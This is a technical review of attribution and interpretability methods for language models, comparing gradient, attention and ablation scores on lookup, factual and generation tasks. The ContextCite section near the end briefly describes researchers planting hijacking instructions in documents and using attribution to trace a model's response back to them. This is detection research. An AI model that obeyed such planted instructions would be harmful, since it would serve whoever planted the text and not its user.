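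Another of Zhang and Wang's results suggests that it often does. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% at the neurons' inputs but only 4.3% at their outputs. Patching a neuron's input has the same effect on the model as patching its output, but an estimate at the input also has to approximate the activation function. Kramár and colleagues used neuron outputs for this reason. Zhang and Wang's explanation is more plausible for the outputs of attention heads, which don't pass directly through an activation function.

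### How much error the correction removes

When the change in activation is large, a single correction can overshoot. Zhang and Wang also split the change into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and second-order term at each step. The upper bound on the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

They tested the correction on attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They swapped names in the indirect-object prompts and replaced one token with a random one in the factual prompts.

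| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | IG, 10 steps per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
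| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | Not run |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step correction removed 82% of the error on the indirect-object task. In Pythia-410M, a one-step correction more than doubled the error, while five steps reduced it to slightly below its uncorrected level. The correction helped much less on factual prompts, where errors remained large in every model.

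Curvature may not be the main reason for those remaining errors. IG along a separate path for each head should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but in Pythia-410M its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. On the factual task in Gemma-2-2B, IG and the five-step correction had almost the same large error. Perhaps the reference effects came from a slightly different intervention than the one these methods approximated.

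### Cheaper than IG, but not always cheaper than patching

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten IG steps per head require 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Their one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on the tasks with the larger models. In smaller models, where the five-step correction and IG used the same number of backward passes, the correction was more accurate on two of nine tasks and neither was significantly better on the other seven.

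However, exact patching needs only 1,024 forward passes per prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. IG along separate paths takes more compute than the exact patching it approximates, so using less compute than this form of IG doesn't make a method practical.

The Hessian correction can take much less compute than patching if all components share one Hessian-vector product. Zhang and Wang describe computing Hδ once for all the changes, then multiplying each component's part of the result by its own change. But each part also includes that component's interactions with all the others. For the function *a* × *b*, the shared calculation assigns *a* an effect of 0.5 instead of 0, the same mistake IG makes on a shared path. Computing a separate product for each component avoids this mistake, but the correction then no longer takes much less compute than patching.

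Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed the methods on indirect-object prompts in Gemma-2-9B. Patching all 14,336 neurons in a layer exactly took 125 seconds. On only 256 neurons, the five-step correction took 169 seconds and eight-step IG took 147 seconds. In a different test on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches.

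They propose spending the time on a few exact patches instead. In each layer, they patch a representative sample of 64 neurons and the 192 others with the largest estimates. They then add the sample's median error to every estimate they haven't checked. If that error is +0.02, an estimate of 0.10 becomes 0.12. This works when most of the errors on a prompt have the same sign.

On the same prompts, the method took 2.7 seconds per layer and reduced the total error from 1.47% to 0.95% of the total effect. Patching only the neurons with the largest estimates took about the same time and reduced the error to 1.29%. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the extra correction is mainly useful when exact sizes matter.

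Zhang and colleagues also tried learning each attention head's typical error on some prompts and using it to correct estimates on others. For average effects on factual prompts, this reduced the error by 75% to 79%. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. They had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors there may not have been typical.

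### Two robot-control models

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They corrupted the instructions by using synonyms or more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects that weren't in the scene, or deleting the instruction. They then restored the output of one attention layer at a time in the part of the model that generates movements, and measured the resulting change in error relative to a recorded demonstration.

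The estimated and true effects had a correlation of 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reversed directions caused some of the worst errors. In four layers of π0.5, attribution patching estimated tiny positive effects, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the true effects were negative and much larger, between −0.05 and −0.35. Without the reversed directions, the correlation was still only 0.10, so the poor estimates must have other causes too.

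Kramár and colleagues had warned that gradients may work less well for whole layers than for heads or neurons, because patching a larger component can cause a more nonlinear response. This doesn't explain why the estimates were good in one model and poor in the other, since Wulff and Cangelosi patched whole attention layers in both. The models differ in how instructions reach the movement generator, among other things, and the experiment can't show which difference matters. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the estimates are the right size, since the correlation would still be 1 if every estimate were half the true effect.

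### When to trust a gradient screen

Attribution patching is most reliable as a way to choose which heads or neurons to patch exactly. Researchers should apply it to the outputs of neurons, and should recompute the softmax for queries and keys. Whole layers are usually few enough to patch exactly, at least on short prompts. A low estimate alone is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, so in a new model it makes sense to patch a random sample of components as well as the highest-ranked ones, and to compare the signs and sizes of the measured effects with the estimates. A small sample would probably have exposed the problem in π0.5.

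These tests all treat exact patching as the right answer, so even a perfect estimate would share its limits. It would still depend on the corrupted prompt, the output measure and the choice between noising and denoising, and it would understate the importance of components that can replace each other, such as the name movers and their backups. Averaging over prompts can also hide components that matter on only a few of them. Kramár and colleagues saw some that responded only to a particular name. A component with an effect of 1 on one prompt in 100 and none on the rest has an average effect of 0.01.

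## Which words of a passage a one-word answer depended on

Researchers can check attribution patching against exact patching, and they can similarly check scores for the words of a prompt by replacing each word and measuring how much the answer changes. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) tested several scores this way, all of which use only attention weights. The standard ones mostly ranked words by how early they appeared in the prompt. A new score, based on the single best route from a word to the answer, predicted the effects of replacements fairly well.

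### Replacing one word at a time

Jin and colleagues used three lookup tasks, all with one-letter answers:

- Single-hop lookup works like the river prompt, but with more records. The model has to give the letter listed for one word, the key.
- In two-hop lookup, the key leads to a word and that word leads to a letter, with a second chain as a distraction.
- In first-value recall, each key appears twice with different letters, and the model has to give the first.

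These prompts were 129 to 298 tokens long, with ordinary prose either between the records or in a block before them. A fourth task used Wikipedia paragraphs and questions such as "What type of animal did onlookers claim was piloting the boat?" Each answer (here, "monkey") was a single word that occurred once in the paragraph.

The final test had 448 lookup prompts and 128 Wikipedia questions. Jin and colleagues ran it on two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and Llama-3.2-3B. In each prompt they scored 12 tokens, including the ones that led to the answer, words from elsewhere in the records or paragraph, and filler. They replaced each one with a random token of the same kind, such as a letter with an unused letter. On the lookup prompts they measured the change in the logit difference between the right letter and a letter that wasn't a value in the prompt, and on the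 Wikipedia questions they measured the change in the answer's log-probability.

The effect of replacing a token depends on the substitute, so they replaced each token twice, with different substitutes, and averaged the sizes of the two changes. They compared rankings with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. Across nine datasets, the rankings from the two replacements had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.71. A score that correlates this well with the effect of one replacement predicts that effect as well as a second replacement does.

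Jin and colleagues had discovered the best-route score on other prompts. They finalized their code and success criteria before measuring any effects on the 576 new prompts, so they couldn't have chosen the score because it happened to do well on those prompts.

### Three scores from the same attention weights

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced the two best-known ways of following attention through several layers, attention rollout and attention flow. They treat the model as a network with one node for each position in each layer. The connection from position j to position i in layer ℓ has the weight

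c_ℓ(i, j) = ½ (A_ℓ(i, j) + δ(i, j)),

where A_ℓ(i, j) is the attention from i to j, averaged over heads, and δ(i, j) is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The δ term stands for the residual stream, which keeps information in place. A route from a token to the readout position uses one connection per layer. The three scores combine these weights differently:

- Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the products.
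- Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from the token to the readout position through all of them together.
- RIFT treats 1/c as an electrical resistance. It adds the resistances along each route, finds the route with the lowest total, and takes 1 divided by that total as the score.

Suppose there are three tokens and two layers, and position 3 is the readout position. In layer 1, position 2 gives 0.8 of its attention to position 1 and 0.2 to itself, while position 3 gives 0.4 to position 1, 0.4 to position 2 and 0.2 to itself. In layer 2, position 3 gives 0.2 to position 1, 0.6 to position 2 and 0.2 to itself. Staying at position 2 in layer 1 then has weight (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6, and moving from position 2 to position 3 in layer 2 has weight 0.6/2 = 0.3.

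| Route | Weights | Product | Smallest weight | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 → 3 | 1.0, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 11.00 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 5.83 |
| 1 → 3 → 3 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 2 → 2 → 3 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5.00 |
| 2 → 3 → 3 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 6.67 |

The routes from a token don't share any connections here, so its attention flow is the sum of the smallest weight on each route. In deeper networks routes do overlap, and computing the flow takes a special algorithm.

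| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attention flow | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| RIFT | 1/5.83 = 0.17 | 1/5.00 = 0.20 |

The readout position attends to both tokens equally in layer 1, but in layer 2 it attends three times as much to position 2 as to position 1. RIFT ranks token 2 first, as we might expect. Rollout and flow rank token 1 first because it has three routes to the readout position and token 2 has two.

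### Early tokens have more routes

Because of the causal mask, a route can only stay where it is or move towards the end of the prompt. In a model with L layers, the number of routes from a token n positions before the readout position is the binomial coefficient

N = C(n + L − 1, L − 1).

With 28 layers, the previous token has 28 routes, because the single step forward can happen in any layer. A token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷ routes. If every connection had the same weight c, the rollout score would grow in proportion to the number of routes, and the flow score would be c(n + 1). RIFT would give every token the same score, c/28.

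Real attention weights are unequal, but the scores still mostly followed position. Attention flow ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts. This is possible because all the flow has to enter the readout position t through the last layer, from positions no earlier than the source s. The flow can't exceed

Σ c_L(t, j), with the sum running over j = s, …, t.

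Moving the source one position earlier adds a term to this sum and removes none. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, the flow equaled the limit, so each token's score depended only on how the readout position distributed its attention in the last layer, not on what the earlier layers had done with the token. In Llama, attention flow followed position less strictly, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.55 between the score and closeness to the end of the prompt. For rollout, this correlation ranged from −0.91 to −0.54 across the datasets.

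Abnar and Zuidema had warned that rollout and flow would favour early tokens in decoders and would need correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. They tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer without a causal mask, in which every token has the same number of routes. There, rollout and flow at the last layer correlated at about 0.7 with the effect of blanking each word, compared with 0.29 for the raw attention weights. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) later proposed a version of attention flow for decoders that doesn't depend on absolute position. Jin and colleagues tested only the uncorrected methods, so their results don't rule out corrected ones.

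### How well the best route predicted replacements

The table shows the average correlation between each score and the effects of replacement. "Closeness" ranks tokens by how near they are to the end.

| Task | Prompts | Two replacements with each other | RIFT | Closeness | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop lookup | 283 | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two-hop lookup | 34 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
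| First-value recall | 131 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

RIFT's correlation with the average of two replacements was between 0.52 and 0.68 in the nine datasets, higher than that of closeness, rollout or flow in all of them. That average is less noisy than a single replacement, so RIFT's apparent advantage over a second replacement on Wikipedia isn't an equal comparison. Against a single replacement, RIFT's correlation was 0.48 to 0.63, or 77% to 96% of the agreement between two replacements. Closeness did well only on two-hop lookup, where the relevant records came just before the question.

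Much of RIFT's success comes from finding the right record, which is easier than ranking all 12 tokens. On the lookup tasks, marking every word in the relevant records would give a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the remaining words, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, although the effects measured with two different replacements also agreed poorly there. RIFT's results were stronger on the Wikipedia prompts, where it ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128. For words that were neither the answer nor shared with the question, its correlation with the measured effects was still 0.42 to 0.44.

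Gradient times input reached only 0.18 to 0.33 on the lookup tasks, and saturated attention may be part of the reason. Jin and colleagues didn't test IG, so the experiment doesn't show whether averaging gradients along a path would have helped. The comparison also depended on how they measured importance. When they used the size of a gradient instead of replacement, rollout did as well as RIFT or better on some of the lookup datasets.

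RIFT took a few milliseconds per prompt, while replacing every token took 4 to 11 seconds. But RIFT uses only the attention weights, so its map is the same whichever output token a researcher asks about. It can't show whether a word made the answer more or less likely, or why the model preferred M to K. IG can explain that preference with a logit difference. RIFT also leaves out the values that attention copies. Adding their lengths to the weights made little difference on the lookup tasks and slightly reduced the correlation on Wikipedia.

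The test did not cover some difficult cases. Prompts had at most 307 tokens, answers were single tokens and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. The Wikipedia set included only questions that the model had answered correctly, and each answer occurred only once in its paragraph. If a passage repeated its answer, replacing one copy might have no effect, so RIFT's scores could differ from the results of the replacement test even if they were sensible for both copies.

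### A possible readout layer

The best route also suggests which layer moves the answer to the readout position. In 94% to 100% of prompts, depending on the dataset, the best route from the answer token had a single jump. On the lookup tasks, 87% of the jumps in Qwen3 happened in layer 20 of 28 in the smaller models and layer 25 of 36 in the larger one. In Llama, the most common layer was 16 of 28, but it accounted for only 51% of prompts.

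A single jump is weak evidence that the information travelled in one step, because RIFT's formula is biased towards such routes. Staying in place for a layer has a resistance between 1 and 2, whereas a jump with attention weight a has a resistance of 2/a, which is 4 for a weight of 0.5 and 40 for a weight of 0.05. An extra jump is therefore worthwhile only if its attention weight is strong. Xu and colleagues estimate that the direct route in Qwen3-8B typically carries 71% of an input's effect, which suggests that indirect routes still matter. Jin and colleagues did not test the proposed readout layer with an intervention. One could block the readout position's attention to the answer token around layer 20 and check whether this changes the answer more than blocking it elsewhere.

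### Integrated gradients inside the layers

A different approach is to apply IG to the hidden states. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) used layer conductance, which measures how much of the change from baseline to real input passes through each position in a given layer:

C_ℓ(s) = Σ_d ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h_{ℓ,s,d}) × (∂h_{ℓ,s,d}/∂α) dα.

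Here h_{ℓ,s,d} is the d-th number in the vector at position s after layer ℓ, and F is the logit of the next token. As in ordinary IG, α scales all the input embeddings from zero to their real values. The scores in each layer add up to the same total change in the logit. If a head copies M from position 3 to position 10, the credit for M moves from position 3 in the layers before that head to position 10 in the layers after it.

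Rahimi and colleagues moved a ten-word window through eight texts, one word at a time, so that the same words appeared at every position. In GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, the last two words received about 30% to 40% of the conductance in early layers, compared with the 20% an even split would give. This share rose with depth until, in the final layer, all the conductance was at the last position. The first two words also received somewhat more conductance than their neighbours in early layers, but this effect was smaller.

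The result for the final layer follows from the architecture, because the model predicts the next token only from the final state at the last position. The gradient with respect to every other final state is therefore zero. Part of the rise in earlier layers must have the same cause, as information gradually collects at the last position. In a late layer, position 10 can receive attribution for a letter that came from position 3, so the layer's conductance doesn't measure how much the model relies on recent words.

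*LIG* also applies IG within layers, but it measures how much each token's vector contributes to the length of the change in another token's vector one layer later, first through attention and then through the MLP. In BERT, *LIG* compared the combined contributions of these two steps with IG applied to the whole layer at once. Their agreement depended much more on the attention baseline than on the MLP baseline. This comparison tests whether the method is consistent with itself and involves no answer or intervention, so *LIG* can't show which words a prediction depended on.

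### Adding curvature and masking

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combined three measurements. The score of token i is

score(i) = M_i × (½ S_i + ½ I_i).

M_i is a version of attention rollout that also accounts for the size of the value vectors. S_i uses the Hessian to measure how sharply the gradient changes near the token's embedding. I_i measures how much masking the token changes the model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the token.

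Pramanik and colleagues included curvature to catch effects that a near-zero gradient misses, but saturation can make the curvature tiny too. In the two-token attention head used earlier, the second-order term raises the predicted drop only from 0.027 to 0.13, while the true drop is 5.00. Masking the token would measure the full effect of removing it, so in such cases the score may depend mostly on I_i. S_i also has no sign and isn't specific to a particular replacement, unlike the second-order correction that Zhang and Wang used for attribution patching.

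HETA's ranking of tokens in GPT-J had a correlation of 0.78 with the effects of patching each token's contribution to the target position. The correlation was 0.53 for HETA without M_i, 0.49 for attention rollout and 0.41 for plain gradients. HETA has an advantage in this comparison because it uses masking, which is an intervention, as patching is. Pramanik and colleagues didn't report how well masking alone did in the patching test. In a related test, at least one of the five highest-scoring tokens came from the relevant passage in 86% of cases for HETA, 77% for HETA without curvature and 73% for HETA without masking. This suggests that curvature helps, though less than masking.

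Some of the other published numbers don't make sense as described. One test scales all attribution scores to sum to one, then subtracts the total on an unrelated passage from the total on the relevant evidence. The result can't exceed 1, yet HETA's average scores are between 4.25 and 5.10. The reported running time is also too short for a model with 6 billion parameters. Masking each token in 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens takes 512,000 runs, which Pramanik and colleagues would have had to complete, along with the other calculations, in 455 seconds on a single GPU. They may have left out or approximated some of the masking.

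### A model's preference or an artefact of the score

Some position bias is real. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) compared the predicted and measured influence of each position in 30 combinations of models and datasets. The predictions were often U-shaped, with more influence at the beginning and end of the text than in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) notes that standard theories based on attention alone predict a collapse of influence onto the first token. A more realistic account of the residual stream reduced the average distance between predicted and measured influence from 0.62 to 0.09. So a version of rollout can predict a position's average influence well, even though standard rollout is poor at ranking the words of a particular prompt.

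In Jin and colleagues' prompts, by contrast, the effects of replacement were almost unrelated to position. Their average correlation with closeness was between −0.19 and 0.12. The relevant record could be almost anywhere and the 12 scored tokens included many relevant words, so differences in content probably mattered more than any general preference for a position. Attention flow's ranking from earliest to latest was therefore an artefact in those prompts.

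Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave models two passages that supported different answers, so the answer revealed which passage the model had used. With long passages, IG and single-token ablation tended to favour the later passage even if the model had used the earlier one, while two scores based on attention weights favoured the earlier passage. The pattern remained when the researchers swapped the passages. They couldn't tell how much of the bias came from the models and how much from the methods. Their IG used only 10 steps and a baseline of padding tokens, which may have contributed. Their ablation also replaced words with padding.

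Rahimi and colleagues found nearly identical position profiles in natural and scrambled text, with correlations above 0.99. This shows that the profiles don't depend on the meaning of the text, but they could still come from a bias in either the model or the conductance score, because both would persist after scrambling.

A more useful control gives every connection the same weight, so that the score depends only on the network's layout. Jin and colleagues did this for effective resistance, another score that combines all routes. When the original weights came from each layer's gradients, the result had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the original ranking. That ranking therefore came almost entirely from the layout rather than from anything the model had learned.

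To measure positional bias in an attribution score, researchers can put the same word at different positions and compare its score at each one with the effect of replacing it there. Suppose replacing a word changes the logit difference by 2 when the word is early and by 1 when it is late, and the word's score is 0.30 early and 0.05 late. The model is twice as sensitive to the word when it is early, but the score is six times as high. Rahimi and colleagues moved the same words through every position but didn't measure the effect of replacing them, while Jin and colleagues measured that effect with each word in only one position.

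## Attributing a generated answer to its sources

When a model generates an answer longer than one token, each token becomes an input to the ones after it. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score for "noir", much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If we hold the French words fixed and score only the prompt, "black" gets the highest score. Both attributions can be correct, but only the second shows which English word "noir" translates.

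Confusing the two can mislead someone looking for the cause of an error. Suppose a summary contains a false claim, and a map of all the input tokens assigns most of the credit to the summary's own preceding words. The model may still have misread a sentence in the source document. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from such a map that the source had nothing to do with the error.

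### Five choices behind every score

Nguyen proposes that researchers state five choices, which together form an "attribution contract":

| Choice | What it settles | In the translation example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Which number to explain | The logit of "noir", its log-probability or its probability |
| Held fixed | Which inputs keep their real values throughout | Nothing, or "Le chien est" |
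| Output | Which part of the text to explain | "noir", or the whole French sentence |
| Process | How the model generates text | One token after another, or by filling in masks over several rounds |
| Eligible features | Which inputs can receive credit | All earlier tokens, or only the English prompt |

Nguyen tested how much these choices matter by applying integrated gradients (IG) to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, on 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. The baseline was all zeros and the score was the logit of each generated token. When every earlier token could receive attribution, the answer's own tokens received 29% of the total, ignoring signs, the question received 25%, and the system prompt received 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the start marker, which acts as an attention sink. The 29% is an average over tokens with very different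 amounts of preceding text, including the first token of each answer, which has no earlier answer tokens.

Nguyen then held the answer's earlier tokens at their real values and scored only the prompt. On average, 56% of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens stayed in the top five, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.63. A plain gradient at the real input would have ranked the prompt tokens identically in both cases, because leaving other tokens out of the map doesn't change the prompt tokens' gradients. IG's ranking changes because the answer's earlier tokens fade in with the prompt along the first path but are fully present from the start of the second.

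The choice of score also changed the ranking of prompt tokens:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

A prompt word that raises every token's logit equally raises the logit of "noir" but leaves its probability unchanged, so the logit can rank words differently from the other two scores. The disagreement between probability and log-probability is more surprising, since one always rises with the other. Their gradients are related by

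∇p = p × ∇log p.

At any single point, this multiplies every token's gradient by the same number, so it can't change the ranking. But p varies along the path, so IG on the probability gives little weight to points where the answer is still unlikely, while IG on the log-probability doesn't discount them this way. Some of the differences in both comparisons may also be numerical error, because IG works poorly on this model for a separate reason.

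### Why expert routing breaks completeness

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many expert sub-networks. The weights given to the chosen experts vary smoothly, but the choice of experts changes abruptly. Suppose a model's output is x when x is below 0.5, and x + 3 from 0.5 upward, where the router picks a different expert. From x = 0 to x = 1 the output rises by 4. The gradient is 1 on both sides of the jump, so integrated gradients (IG) gives x a score of 1 and misses the other 3. Using more integration steps doesn't help, because no gradient includes the jump.

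On 60 of the questions, Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change. The median gap was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen kept the experts that the router had chosen for the real input, the median fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. The gap shrank on all 60 questions with 50 steps and on 57 with 200.

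Fixing the experts also changes what the scores explain. In the example, with the second expert always in place, the output rises from 3 to 4. The score of 1 is now exact, but it accounts for a change of 1 instead of 4, and nothing receives credit for the switch between experts.

For comparison, Nguyen ran IG on Steerling-8B, the diffusion model from Guide Labs, where Nguyen works. Its gap mostly shrank as the number of steps grew, reaching 13% with 2,048 steps in one version. The two models differ in many ways besides routing, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison within OLMoE.

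The OLMoE rankings were still useful. Removing tokens in order of their scores lowered the output faster than removing them in random order for 91% of the generated tokens. In the reverse test, which reveals the highest-scoring tokens first, the rankings beat random order for 78%. Incomplete scores can still do well because these tests use only the order of the scores, not their sum. If three tokens have true effects of 8, 4 and 2 and receive scores of 4, 2 and 1, the scores miss half the change but rank the tokens correctly. The size of the completeness gap correlated only weakly with success in the two tests (−0.26 and −0.22). Random order is easy to beat, though, in prompts with a lot of formatting. Missing part of the change also doesn't make a method more informative, even though it means that the impossibility theorem for complete, linear methods no longer strictly applies.

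### Passing credit back through earlier sentences

Holding the earlier part of an answer fixed gives the prompt credit only for its direct influence. This limitation matters most when a model writes out its reasoning. For example, suppose the prompt is "Ann has 3 apples. Ben has twice as many. An apple costs 2 euros", followed by a question about the cost of Ben's apples. The model writes "Ben has 6 apples", then "They cost 12 euros". Once the first of these sentences is fixed, the model can produce the second without using the sentence about Ann.

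Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduced a method called CAGE to include this indirect influence. It starts from any attribution method and scores how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, whether in the prompt or the answer. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that each generated sentence has one unit of credit to give out. Let A(t, i) be the share that sentence t gives to sentence i. The total credit that t gives to a prompt sentence p is

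C(t, p) = A(t, p) + Σ A(t, i) × C(i, p),

with the sum running over all generated sentences i before t. Suppose the shares are as follows, leaving out the question:

| Generated sentence | Ann has 3 | Ben has twice as many | An apple costs 2 euros | Ben has 6 apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ben has 6 apples" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| "They cost 12 euros" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

"Ben has 6 apples" gets 0.6 of the credit for the final sentence, and we split that equally between its two sources. The total credit is then 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the sentence about Ann, 0.1 + 0.30 = 0.40 for the one about Ben, and 0.30 for the price. Counting only direct influence would leave the sentence about Ann with no credit, although the answer would be 16 euros if Ann had 4 apples.

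CAGE assumes that influence composes by multiplication, as attention rollout does between layers. This is reasonable if each step passes on a single quantity, but a sentence can contain several pieces of information. Suppose the prompt also mentions that Ben is tall, and the model writes "Tall Ben has 6 apples". If 0.4 of that sentence's credit goes to the remark about height, CAGE passes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 of the credit for the price to Ben's height, even though his height doesn't affect the price. Dropping negative scores causes a different error. If a prompt sentence raises the answer's score by 1 directly and lowers it by 1 through an intermediate step, its total effect is zero, but CAGE keeps only the positive part. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction and don't claim that it reproduces the model's computation.

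One evaluation compared CAGE with direct influence alone for five attribution methods in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test used arithmetic problems padded with the words "Unrelated sentence." and measured how many of the relevant sentences received close to an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons on this test and in all 120 comparisons in deletion tests on three datasets.

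These results are good evidence that indirect influence matters, but weaker evidence for the multiplication rule. The first test gives higher scores when credit is spread evenly, and combining many routes tends to spread it that way. The deletion tests measured the probability of the original text and didn't let the model rewrite its intermediate steps. Versions of CAGE without the normalization also beat direct influence in Qwen3-8B, so the improvement doesn't depend on the exact rule. A more direct test would change Ann's 3 apples to 4 or make Ben short, have the model solve the problem again, and compare the changes in the answer with CAGE's scores.

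### Removing sources at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, attribute a statement to whole sentences without using gradients or the model's internal states. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep or remove each source at random with equal probability, and compute the probability p that the model would still write the original statement.
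3. Repeat this with different random selections.
4. Fit a linear model to the results, log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if not.

The weight wᵢ is the score of source i. The logarithm is there because a straight line can go above 1 or below 0, while a probability can't. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the weights with LASSO, which penalizes the sum of their absolute values and so sets many of them to exactly zero. LASSO works here because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adapts the same procedure to single tokens.

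Random removal partly solves the problem of repeated information. Suppose two sentences both contain the answer, and the left-hand side of the equation is 4 if at least one is present and −4 if both are missing. Removing either one alone has no effect. But across random selections, the average is 4 when the first sentence is present and 0 when it is absent, because the second is also missing in half of those cases. Without the LASSO penalty, each sentence therefore gets a weight of 4, half of their joint effect of 8. The method works less well with more copies. With five, each gets a weight of only 0.5, because the other four are all missing in just one of 16 random selections.

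Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested attribution scores by removing the highest-scoring sources and measuring the drop in the statement's log-probability. They also removed random sets of sources and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities, called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). In question answering and summarization with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and removing one source at a time. Attention came close to ContextCite with Llama but did poorly with Phi.

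*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* repeated the tests on Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models, and ContextCite's LDS ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 across three datasets. The LDS favours ContextCite because both use random removals. AttriBoT, which approximates the effect of removing one source at a time, scored 0.75 to 0.94. In Qwen3-8B, removing AttriBoT's top source had a larger effect than removing ContextCite's on all three datasets.

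ContextCite can also show why a model behaved unexpectedly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in documents to hijack the model's response, and the planted text received the highest score more than 95% of the time. In one apparent miss, the model had refused to summarize an article, and the highest score went to a sentence about a protester's self-immolation. The model also refused without the planted text, so the score was probably right.

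### A number of runs that doesn't grow with the prompt

Removing each of n tokens in turn takes n runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (November 2026) showed in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* how to estimate all n effects with a number of runs that doesn't depend on n, provided the model meets a condition they call stability.

They give every token a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed), which scales down the attention it receives from every head. The output φ is then a smooth function of these weights, and a Taylor expansion around the full prompt gives the effect of removing token i:

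φ(token i removed) − φ(full prompt) = T⁽¹⁾ᵢ + T⁽²⁾ᵢᵢ + T⁽³⁾ᵢᵢᵢ + …

One backward pass gives the first term for all tokens. The second terms lie on the diagonal of an n × n matrix whose other entries describe interactions between tokens, and computing the whole matrix would take too long. Instead, one can estimate the i-th diagonal entry by multiplying the matrix by a random vector, then multiplying the i-th entry of the result by the i-th entry of that vector. Suppose the first row is (3, 5), where 3 is the number we want and 5 is an interaction. The random vector (1, 1) gives 3 + 5 = 8 and (1, −1) gives 3 − 5 = −2, which average to 3. Liaw and colleagues use complex random numbers to extend this idea to the higher terms, and they call each measurement a sketch. They compute the effect exactly for the tokens with the noisiest estimates.

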